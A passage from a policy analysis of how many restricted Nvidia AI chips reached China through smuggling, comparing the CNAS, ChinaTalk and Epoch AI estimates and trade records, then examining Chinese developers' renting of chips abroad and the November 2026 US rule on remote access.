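The CNAS model, published in June 2025, used the same two smuggling routes but based the number of front companies and the size of their orders on reported cases where possible. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval of about 17,500 to 780,000. These figures came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how much the total varies.

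Six news outlets have reported large-scale smuggling, including one order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A Chinese start-up founder guessed in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. CNAS also drew on 132 listings it had found on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers mentioned their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings of individual cards about 400. From these figures, CNAS inferred that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

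The researchers called the listings patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers can advertise the same shipment, and a seller with no chips may claim to have a thousand to attract a customer. The count could also be too low, because the search wasn't exhaustive and stock on sale in one month leaves out chips that buyers had already installed. The founder's guess doesn't confirm the figure of 100,000, because the founder was talking about all the H100s in China and the listings cover only those for sale. If both numbers were exactly right, nearly every H100 in the country would have been unsold.

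### ChinaTalk's total through 2025

Aqib Zakaria extended the estimate by a year in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, spring 2026). The new median was 452,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 193,500 to 1,345,000.

Zakaria took CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, counted each as one H100, and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a new simulation. The low end of the range is 17,500 plus 176,000, and the high end is 780,000 plus 565,000. Adding the ends makes sense only if an estimate that is too high for one year is also too high for the next. Otherwise some of the errors cancel and the true range is narrower. Counting every 2024 chip as an H100 overstates their computing power, because the CNAS model included many weaker A100s. Epoch AI puts the same chips at about 103,000 H100e.

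Before the Supermicro indictment, Zakaria's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. Zakaria then raised the lower bound to reflect the charges, which increased the median by 30%, to 312,000.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100e through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird (2023 forecast, 95% interval) | – | 5,500 (150–200,000) | – |
| CNAS | 140,000 (17,500–780,000) | – | – |
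| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (193,500–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates in the last two rows are closer in number of chips than in H100e because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix of chips. It estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and a B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. With that mix, ChinaTalk's 216,000 chips would equal about 370,000 H100e instead of 312,000, which would close about a third of the gap between the two estimates for 2025.

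### Counting the chips that left

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways, because a smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. For the first, which it calls diversion, the basic sum is:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that arrived ÷ share detected

The alleged chips come from 12 cases in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. They leave out attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Suppose half of that compute reached China, which is 141,000 H100e. The total then depends on how much of the smuggling these cases represent:

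| Share detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.41 million |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 60% | 235,000 |
| 80% | 176,000 |

The full model uses a range for each case, with $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips going to China. It then subtracts about 20% for inaccurate reporting. The resulting median is 530,000 H100e, close to the simple sum, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

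Epoch AI's estimate depends mostly on the detection rate, which is a guess. It uses a median of about 25%, influenced by studies of tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI reasons that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments, so they should detect more than they would by intercepting goods. That is sensible, but tax evasion may be easier to detect, because tax authorities receive a return from each taxpayer every year and GPU owners don't file similar reports on where their chips are. Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Using the second would raise the low result in the table from 176,000 to 235,000.

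Dividing by a fixed detection rate is also a problem. Without Supermicro, the alleged total would be about 141,000 H100e, and the simple sum at 25% detection would give 282,000. Adding the case doubles the answer to 564,000, although the number of chips in China did not change with the indictment. The discovery of an old scheme should partly raise the estimated share of smuggling that investigators have detected, not just the estimated total. Keeping the rate at 25% as more old cases come to light would keep inflating the total.

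Two cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e), account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged compute. Neither quantity is proven. Epoch AI has some basis for assuming that at least half of the Supermicro servers arrived, since prosecutors allege that "most" of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Counting only the $510 million that prosecutors specify, and none of Megaspeed's chips, would cut the alleged total to about 59,000 H100e. Even if all of that arrived and made up only a quarter of the trade, the smuggled total would be 236,000 H100e, below the published 90% interval.

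People have admitted to smuggling only a tiny share of the alleged compute. According to the Hao Global plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, which is 0.6% of the alleged total. Sun's later guilty plea in the Supermicro case supports the claim that servers went to China illegally but does not establish how many. Two other entries, worth $140 million and $250 million, add up to the $390 million in the Singapore fraud case, where the government did not know the servers' final destination.

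Double counting within the table matters much less. The brokers known as William and Mike, for example, could have bought from one of the larger schemes, but all five entries based on sellers and small traders make up only about 3% of the alleged compute. The overlap would be serious if Megaspeed and Company-1 were the same business, but they appear not to be, since reporting links Megaspeed to other suppliers.

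Cases made public since April 2026 give limited evidence of how much of the trade was still hidden then. The October charges against Greg Lui cover more than $300 million worth of servers from 2023 and 2024. At the price of the one shipment described in detail, that is around 8,500 chips, which would add about 3% to the alleged total if they were all H100s. If three-quarters of the trade was still hidden in April, one might expect larger new cases than this. But charges can come years after shipments, so a few months without another case as large as the Supermicro one is weak evidence that investigators have found most of the trade.

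### Counting the chips on sale

The second method starts on China's grey market, where sellers advertise restricted chips fairly openly:

smuggled chips = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share sold through vendors

The vendor counts come from journalists. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were active on online marketplaces, and its reporters were in direct contact with 25. The next month, The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI used these reports to set a 90% range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024. It widened the range to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters tried to count them.

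Sales per vendor are far less certain. Many sellers told the Journal they received dozens of chips a month, which would be a few hundred a year. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI therefore uses the earlier CNAS model's 95% range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year per vendor.

In proportional terms, the middle of the 2024 vendor range is about 75 and the middle of the sales range is about 1,560. Multiplying them gives about 118,000 chips. The median assumption is that these vendors handled 82% of smuggled chips and end users arranged the rest, which brings the total to about 144,000. This is close to the 2024 estimate of 140,000, as expected, because the inputs are largely the same.

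The possible total ranges from about 7,800 chips, if 38 vendors sold 204 each, to 1.8 million, if 150 vendors sold 12,000 each, though both extremes are unlikely. Most of the spread comes from sales per vendor, which vary by a factor of 59, while the number of vendors varies by a factor of four. Seeing the accounts of a few large dealers would therefore narrow the estimate more than finding every shop in Shenzhen.

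The uncertainty in the total also depends heavily on whether vendors' sales rise and fall together. Treating each vendor's sales as independent would let high and low sellers cancel out, making the total look much more certain than it is. Assuming that every vendor sold the same amount would remove this cancellation entirely. Epoch AI chose something in between, allowing for both market-wide swings and differences between vendors. Its resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

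Some of the vendors may be the same seller, since one distributor can run several online stores. A chip that passes from one broker to another can also be counted in both brokers' sales. Both problems would raise the estimate. Reporters also wouldn't find dealers who sell only to customers they already know, which would lower it.

### The $1 billion quarter

The best evidence on the size of the Chinese market is a July 2025 Financial Times investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Drawing on dozens of sales contracts and company filings and on interviews with people who had direct knowledge of the deals, it concluded that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips had reached China in about three months. Distributors started selling B200s in May, shortly after the United States restricted the H20, and the B200 was the most sought-after and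 most widely available chip on the market. One reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million.

Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. A full year at that rate would be 176,000 H100e, while Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000. If that estimate is right, the newspaper found only a little over a third of the trade, which is plausible for reporters limited to the documents they could get. But the H20 restriction probably made smuggling unusually high in those months, in which case the newspaper found an even smaller share.

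The $1 billion may include some of the servers that prosecutors accuse the Supermicro defendants of diverting. The alleged $510 million in shipments took place in April and May 2025, and Supermicro machines were popular with the resellers in the Financial Times report, which also mentions Dell and Asus servers but doesn't give a number for each brand. Adding the two figures would probably count some chips twice. Epoch AI avoids this by treating evidence from the export side and the Chinese side as two measurements of the same total.

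According to Quartz, Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres. This is evidence of how many chips they hoped to get, but it doesn't show that they received any.

### How averaging changed the result

Epoch AI's published combined figure of 660,000 is higher than one would expect from its two methods. The diversion method has a median of 530,000 and the resale method 700,000, so the midpoint is 615,000. Epoch AI gives more weight to diversion, which should put the combined figure somewhat below that midpoint.

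Epoch AI combined its two methods by averaging random draws from each, and acknowledges that this raised the median and narrowed the interval. The median rose because both distributions are skewed, with high values much further from the median than low ones. Suppose each method gave 300,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million with equal probability. Each would have a median of 500,000. But if you draw one number from each method and average the pair, the median of the averages is 900,000, because five of the nine possible pairs include a 1.5 million, which brings their average to at least 900,000.

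The narrowing is harder to justify than the higher median. Averaging makes an estimate more precise if the errors are independent, but it makes less sense when the uncertainty is about which of two methods to believe. A more cautious approach is to keep both sets of results and treat each method as possibly right. With 60% of the weight on the diversion method, and assuming typical skewed distributions, this gives a median of roughly 590,000 and a 90% interval of about 190,000 to 1.9 million.

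One of the main claims in Epoch AI's study is that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000 H100e. Under the same assumptions about the distribution's shape, the study's diversion method alone gives about a one-in-five chance that the total is lower, so "probable" would be a fairer word.

### One line of research

The estimates agree more closely than one would expect from their wide intervals, but they are not independent. Erich Grunewald co-wrote the 2023 forecast and, with Tim Fist, the model for 2024. Zakaria used that model's result for 2024 in ChinaTalk's total. Epoch AI took its figures for sales per vendor from the same model, and thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for their comments. The newer studies also rely on the same indictment and the same Financial Times investigation. If The New York Times or the Journal misjudged the number of sellers in the summer of 2024,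 the error affects nearly every estimate published since.

A second estimate of China's total compute does little to confirm Zakaria's smuggling figure. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated that Chinese developers would need 2.8 million H100e for the work they do. Zakaria had independently reached about the same total by adding up the supply. But smuggled chips are only 16% of Zakaria's total, which also includes chips rented abroad and has a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Smuggling could be close to zero, or twice as high as Zakaria estimated, and the total would still fall well inside that range.

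### Smuggled chips as a share of China's compute

The number of smuggled chips means little without knowing what else China had. Epoch AI says that the nearly 300,000 H100e in its list of allegations would equal about a quarter of the compute China had imported legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million H100e. Adding smuggled chips to it gives these shares:

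| Smuggled (H100e) | Total in China (H100e) | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.49 million | 19% |
| 660,000 | 1.86 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

So smuggling could have been a useful supplement or the largest single source of compute in the country. China's total supply is also uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates legal imports at 460,000 H100e and domestic production at 904,000, nearly 1.4 million in total. Adding its estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e makes the smuggled share 25%, and means China got about as much compute from smugglers as from legal imports.

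That comparison somewhat overstates the smuggled chips' share of computing power, because nearly half of the lawful total is H20s, and the H100e unit understates how useful those are for running models. CNAS allowed for this in its estimates for 2024, in which smuggled chips provided a median of 6% of the compute China acquired for running models and 10% of the compute it acquired for training. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* cites Grunewald for a wider range of one-tenth to one-half of training capacity in 2024. The bottom of that range is the median estimate from his own model.

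Headline figures can make the smuggled share of China's AI compute look larger by including chips that never entered the country. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. In ChinaTalk's figures, well over two-thirds of that compute is rented remotely.

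One possible ceiling on the smuggled amount comes from outside this line of research. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to dense 16-bit arithmetic, which is a guess, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting a legal and domestic supply of 1.2 to 1.4 million leaves 200,000 to 400,000 for smuggled chips, towards the lower end of the estimates. This ceiling is unreliable because official statistics may omit chips that private companies would rather not report, and may include older hardware that the other estimates ignore.

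### What trade records show

Customs data do not depend on what prosecutors allege or dealers claim. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a later check by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

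Smuggling would explain a gap in this direction. Someone sending restricted servers out of Malaysia has reason to hide them from Malaysian officials, but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, since China doesn't prohibit the chips' resale. Two shipments that Malaysian officials stopped in 2026 show how export records can miss servers. In June they found 72 servers that had arrived by air in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport and were due to go on to another Asian country, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Goods that only pass through such a zone may not count as Malaysian exports. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the other shipment was falsely declared as electric components. It would have appeared in the statistics under the wrong heading.

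Such gaps can also have innocent explanations. Importing countries often record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where it is going next. If a server is built in Malaysia and sold to China through Singapore, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that trade through Hong Kong similarly pushed US figures for imports from China above the exports that China reported. Importers also usually include freight and insurance in the value, and the two customs services may classify the same machine differently. Many servers contain no restricted chips.

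Differences in routing and classification could make one figure six times the other, at least for a single product and a single pair of countries, but freight and insurance could not. CFR found that the overall gap between American and Chinese records from 2018 to 2024 was only 1.3%, but that there were large shifts within that total. The Malaysian gap is therefore consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

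If the whole $3.2 billion was smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 75,000 to 100,000 chips at $31,000 to $42,000 each. That is around a fifth of the 449,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimates for 2024 and 2025. The rest would have had to take other routes or reach China under a different description. Other routes certainly exist, and some of the alleged shipments went to Hong Kong or came straight from the United States. The trade records support a large trade through Malaysia, but they are equally consistent with a national total of 200,000 chips or 450,000.

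Malaysia imported enough GPUs to cover the $3.2 billion gap. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that the country bought $6.45 billion worth in the first four months of 2025, up from $4.88 billion in all of 2024, and traces the numbers to Taiwanese government data quoted on social media. The gap is less than a third of that 16-month total. The surge prompted suspicions of smuggling at the time, but Malaysia was also building data centres quickly, and buyers had a reason to hurry because the Biden-era permit system was due to start in May.

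Individual shipments found in trade records account for only a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese government procurement records, it found another 56 chips, which universities and research institutions bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. At the price those buyers paid, about $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would have held around 450 chips, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

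Better data may come from Malaysia. Since July 2025, companies have had to notify the Malaysian government at least 30 days before exporting high-performance American AI chips (Bloomberg, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025). The government now plans to review past shipments with help from customs, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). A company-by-company comparison of the chips that entered Malaysia with those still there would be more useful than another simulation.

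## Renting restricted chips in data centres outside China

Chinese developers probably get more computing power from restricted chips they rent abroad than from smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's figures imply roughly 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of rented compute by the end of 2025, more than twice its estimate for smuggling. US law generally allowed these rentals until 19 November 2026, even though the same customers would have needed a licence to buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires licences for larger rentals. A rented chip is as good as an owned one for most technical purposes, but the US government can cut off access to it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI dropped a $150 million deal in the week BIS announced the rule.

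### How a rental works

A cloud company outside China buys the servers and owns them throughout. It puts them in its own data centre or in leased space. The Chinese developer signs a contract for a certain number of servers over a fixed period, often with a large deposit, as Alibaba did with Megaspeed. The cloud company can use that contract to raise money for the hardware.

Many deals have an intermediary. The developer may sign through a subsidiary in Singapore, or rent from a reseller that rents from the owner. Each additional intermediary makes it harder for Nvidia or a server maker to learn who will use the chips.

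To train a model, the developer's engineers log in over the internet, install their software, load the training data and start the run. The chips constantly exchange results with one another inside the building, so the distance to China doesn't slow the training. The run produces a file of weights, the numbers the model has learned. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can carry to Beijing in under two and a half hours. The developer can then run the model on whatever chips it has in China.

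A Chinese company can also leave its model's weights on the rented servers and answer users' requests from there. A signal takes about 45 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur and back, a delay that a chatbot user would not notice.

Training data can be harder to move than model weights, especially if it includes video. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers. The plan was to build a model and take it back to China, and no restricted chips entered the country.

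### Which companies have rented chips

Newspapers reported the best-known arrangements, relying on documents and unnamed sources. No court has examined the arrangements, and most were probably lawful if they worked as described.

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced the purchase of a cluster in Jakarta that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, rented. Aivres, the Inspur affiliate that supplied Megaspeed, sold the cluster's 32 racks of Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. That is about $3.1 million a rack, close to what Megaspeed agreed to pay, so Indosat does not seem to have paid a premium for having a Chinese tenant.

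The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was the main user of a cluster of AI chips near Osaka, through an arrangement made with an intermediary. The cluster belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company that had previously worked in marketing data. Japan is a close US ally, and few people were looking for diversion there. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had larger plans in Malaysia with a company called Aolani Cloud.

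| Chinese customer | Owner and location | Chips | H100e (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company | Data centre in Malaysia | About 2,400, if each server held eight | Unknown |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Osaka | About 15,000 Blackwells | 37,500 |
| ByteDance (planned) | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |

The US government said in July 2026 that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). The number of chips is unknown. Buying the systems would have required a licence, but renting them abroad generally would not, so the alleged purchase is a much more serious accusation than the rental.

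### How much compute is rented

The figure of 1 million H100e comes from subtraction. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100e of compute by the end of 2025. Subtracting its estimates for domestic chips (904,000), legal imports (460,000) and smuggled chips (452,000) leaves just under 1 million for rentals. The result is rough because medians don't add up exactly and the 90% range for the total runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

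The reported deals account for only part of that amount. INF Tech's and Tencent's clusters come to about 43,000 H100e, and ByteDance's plan dates from after the period the estimate covers. All of Megaspeed's known imports would add perhaps 240,000, assuming that half were Blackwells and that none went to China. About 700,000 H100e would therefore have to come from other deals. That is plausible, since private companies have little reason to announce a lawful rental. But the estimate is no more reliable than the smuggling totals, and probably less so.

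If Chinese companies rented a million H100e of chips, they would use some of them to serve users abroad rather than to train the best models. Companies such as ByteDance have large businesses outside China and need servers near their foreign users, so some of this compute would have been abroad even without export controls.

### Why renting was generally lawful before November 2026

The legal position went back to January 2009, when BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The regulations cover the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who sends in data and gets back a result receives none of these. BIS took the same view of foreigners who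 used software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no controlled technology.

That reasoning was sensible when the typical cloud customer was running a website or a weather model. But after BIS extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign operations in November 2023, Alibaba needed a licence to buy a single H100 for its own data centre in Malaysia, yet could use thousands of them there without one if another company owned them.

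Ownership was therefore the main limit, though for a while some exporters were unsure whether it still applied. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of the requirement into a new worldwide provision, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce that rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the older requirement still applied.

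The same guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice. It did not define the term, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out. An operator with Chinese owners and unlicensed chips could hardly tell whether it qualified.

BIS warned in May 2025 that a cloud company might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A cloud company that bought chips on a Chinese company's behalf, rather than for its own rental business, also risked breaking the rule on ownership.

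The November 2026 rule makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Companies that rented out chips relying on earlier legal opinions that this was lawful may still have to defend those deals.

### The rule on remote access

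The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, three days after the agency made it public. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the 2018 export control law to skip the usual advance notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may change the rule afterwards.

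The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the remote access rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Treasury secretary had been blaming the commerce secretary over Megaspeed, which may help explain why BIS did not write the rule.

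The rule controls the shipment of chips to the company that rents them out, and does not treat the renting itself as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to certain customers. Those customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson describes the rule as covering data centres in those countries, but it applies according to where the customer is based, so the data centre itself can be in a country such as Norway.

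"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. TPP is the speed measure that BIS uses for single chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s (95 servers), or around 300 B200s. INF Tech's cluster was about eight times the limit, and ByteDance's planned cluster was more than a hundred times the limit.

The limit still allows a developer to train a model that was close to the frontier two years ago without its chip provider needing a licence under this provision. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. With 760 chips, that would take around five months. Training a leading model today with that many chips would be far too slow.

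Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up compute across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system. Operators therefore can't avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer over several buildings.

BIS's wording applies the requirement to chips destined for a data centre with such a customer, apparently including chips meant for other tenants. An operator with one large Chinese client could therefore need permission for its whole expansion. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating Chinese customers from the others. Some operators will surely decide not to serve the Chinese client at all.

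BIS will review applications case by case. This is milder than the presumption of denial a Chinese company faces if it tries to buy the chips for its own data centre abroad, and it gives the administration wide discretion. If BIS approves most applications, the rule will work more like a reporting system than a ban.

The rule also applies to data centres that have already received their chips. If one later starts providing Chinese companies with compute above the limit, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence. Data centres that had such customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". That penalty would worry a cloud company that plans to buy each new generation of Nvidia chips much more than one that already has all the chips it wants.

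BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop, reasoning that they don't pose the same threat. The exemption matters most to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run both recommenders and large AI models. The same chips can do either job, so a data centre operator that sees only that its servers are busy may not know which one a customer is running.

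The rule also applies to chips in foreign-made servers, such as those built in Taiwan or Malaysia. US export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American content, under what lawyers call the *de minimis* provisions, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't rely on those provisions here.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule's second main part addresses both diversion and renting. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

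Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they file the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia could therefore keep receiving chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor could not. This gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage in the region. Exempt companies must still follow the separate rule on Chinese customers.

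Under the country requirement, a company in Johor has to apply for a licence, so BIS learns about the buyer before the chips leave. Under the remote-access provision, an exporter shipping to most of Europe doesn't have to apply if it sees no sign of a large Chinese tenant, so BIS depends on what exporters and landlords find out about their customers.

BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Foreign companies involved could be added to the Entity List.

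The rule also makes two changes that have less to do with rentals. One makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements to have advanced chips made or packaged elsewhere. McGuire sees this as restoring limits on Chinese shell companies that order AI chips from the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung. The other formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including a classification that would have put some model weights under export control.

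### Gaps and objections

Politicians who had complained about renting welcomed the rule. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said the rule closed a loophole that China had exploited for years. Chinese firms can still buy AI chips inside the United States under the rule, a loophole that McGuire has criticised.

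Renting inside the United States also seems to be a gap. The new requirement applies when somebody exports chips or moves them abroad, so it would appear not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips Nvidia delivered to a data centre in Virginia. The rule is therefore narrower than a ban on Chinese access to American chips. There is a case for leaving the gap open, because American officials can question an American data centre operator far more easily than a Malaysian one.

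The threshold constrains training more than it constrains running finished models. A large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together, which the "linked" test covers. But a company can run copies of a finished model at many small, unconnected sites. Ten unconnected providers with 700 H100s each would give it 7,000 chips, and no single provider would exceed the limit. The comment period may settle whether BIS would treat ten such contracts with one customer as separate. Morrison Foerster regards the threshold and the way BIS adds up compute as key subjects for industry comments.

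Disguised customers are the more obvious problem. The rule covers indirect access, and BIS expects data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. As with exports, however, an operator's liability depends on what it knows, and even an honest operator may accept a reseller in Singapore with a Malaysian director. In the hard-drive case, the Journal reported that the Chinese company had set up a Malaysian firm with local directors to sign for the servers. Policing such arrangements is part of the general problem of enforcement.

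The strongest commercial objection to restricting these rentals resembles Jensen Huang's argument about exports. A cloud company in Jakarta that loses its Chinese customers will buy fewer Nvidia chips, and Chinese developers will have more reason to use Huawei's. This seems right, but Chinese chipmakers can't yet supply enough chips even for the domestic market, so for the next year or two Chinese developers probably couldn't replace most of the computing power they lost.

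### How good a substitute renting is

Renting can cost less than smuggling. A data-centre operator outside China pays the ordinary price for a B300 server, a little over half the $1 million that one costs on China's grey market. The operator can therefore make a healthy profit and still charge less than a smuggled server would cost over its useful life. Rented servers also come with Nvidia's support and repairs, which smuggled ones lack. However, the customer owns no hardware when the contract ends.

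Renting abroad has only small technical drawbacks. A developer may have to wait for an operator to build a data centre, and a team with a lot of video data may end up flying hard drives there, but once the data arrives the work is the same as it would be in China.

A developer that rents chips abroad keeps its data and unreleased model on machines that another company physically controls. The risk that someone copies the weights matters less to a developer like Moonshot, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Chinese law also restricts sending personal data abroad, which makes foreign servers awkward for a bank or hospital that wants a model trained on its own records.

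The serious weakness of renting is dependence on the provider. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen keeps working whatever BIS does next, but a rented one is available only as long as the provider is willing to supply it, and the provider needs Nvidia more than it needs any one customer. Moonshot's experience in November 2026 shows how quickly this can matter.

Early that month, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies. Hess (2026) noted in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that US law did not restrict such rentals at the time. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for running models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. After BIS announced the rule, Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia,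 according to two sources cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

If the $150 million covered the full price of the hardware, as Alibaba's deposits with Megaspeed did, it would have bought about 43 racks, or 3,100 chips. Replacing them with the same number of smuggled chips, in B300 servers at grey-market prices, would cost around $390 million, excluding electricity.

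Moonshot may have tried renting inside China on a smaller scale. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the company signed a deal for 32 of these servers, which would hold 256 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, they show that renting and smuggling can overlap, because someone has to bring a B300 into China before a developer can rent it there.

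The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign chips. That implies a gap of about six months now. This is the most direct statement available of how much renting helps a Chinese developer, and it suggests that chips available in China could only partly replace rented ones. But it is a private company forecast, passed on by people whose motives are unknown. It also assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the rule permits smaller rentals and lets companies that rent out chips apply for licences for larger ones, so Moonshot's actual delay could be shorter. ByteDance and Alibaba have far more money and more chips of their own, so the forecast is of little help in judging how they would cope.

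## How much computing power Chinese developers lost

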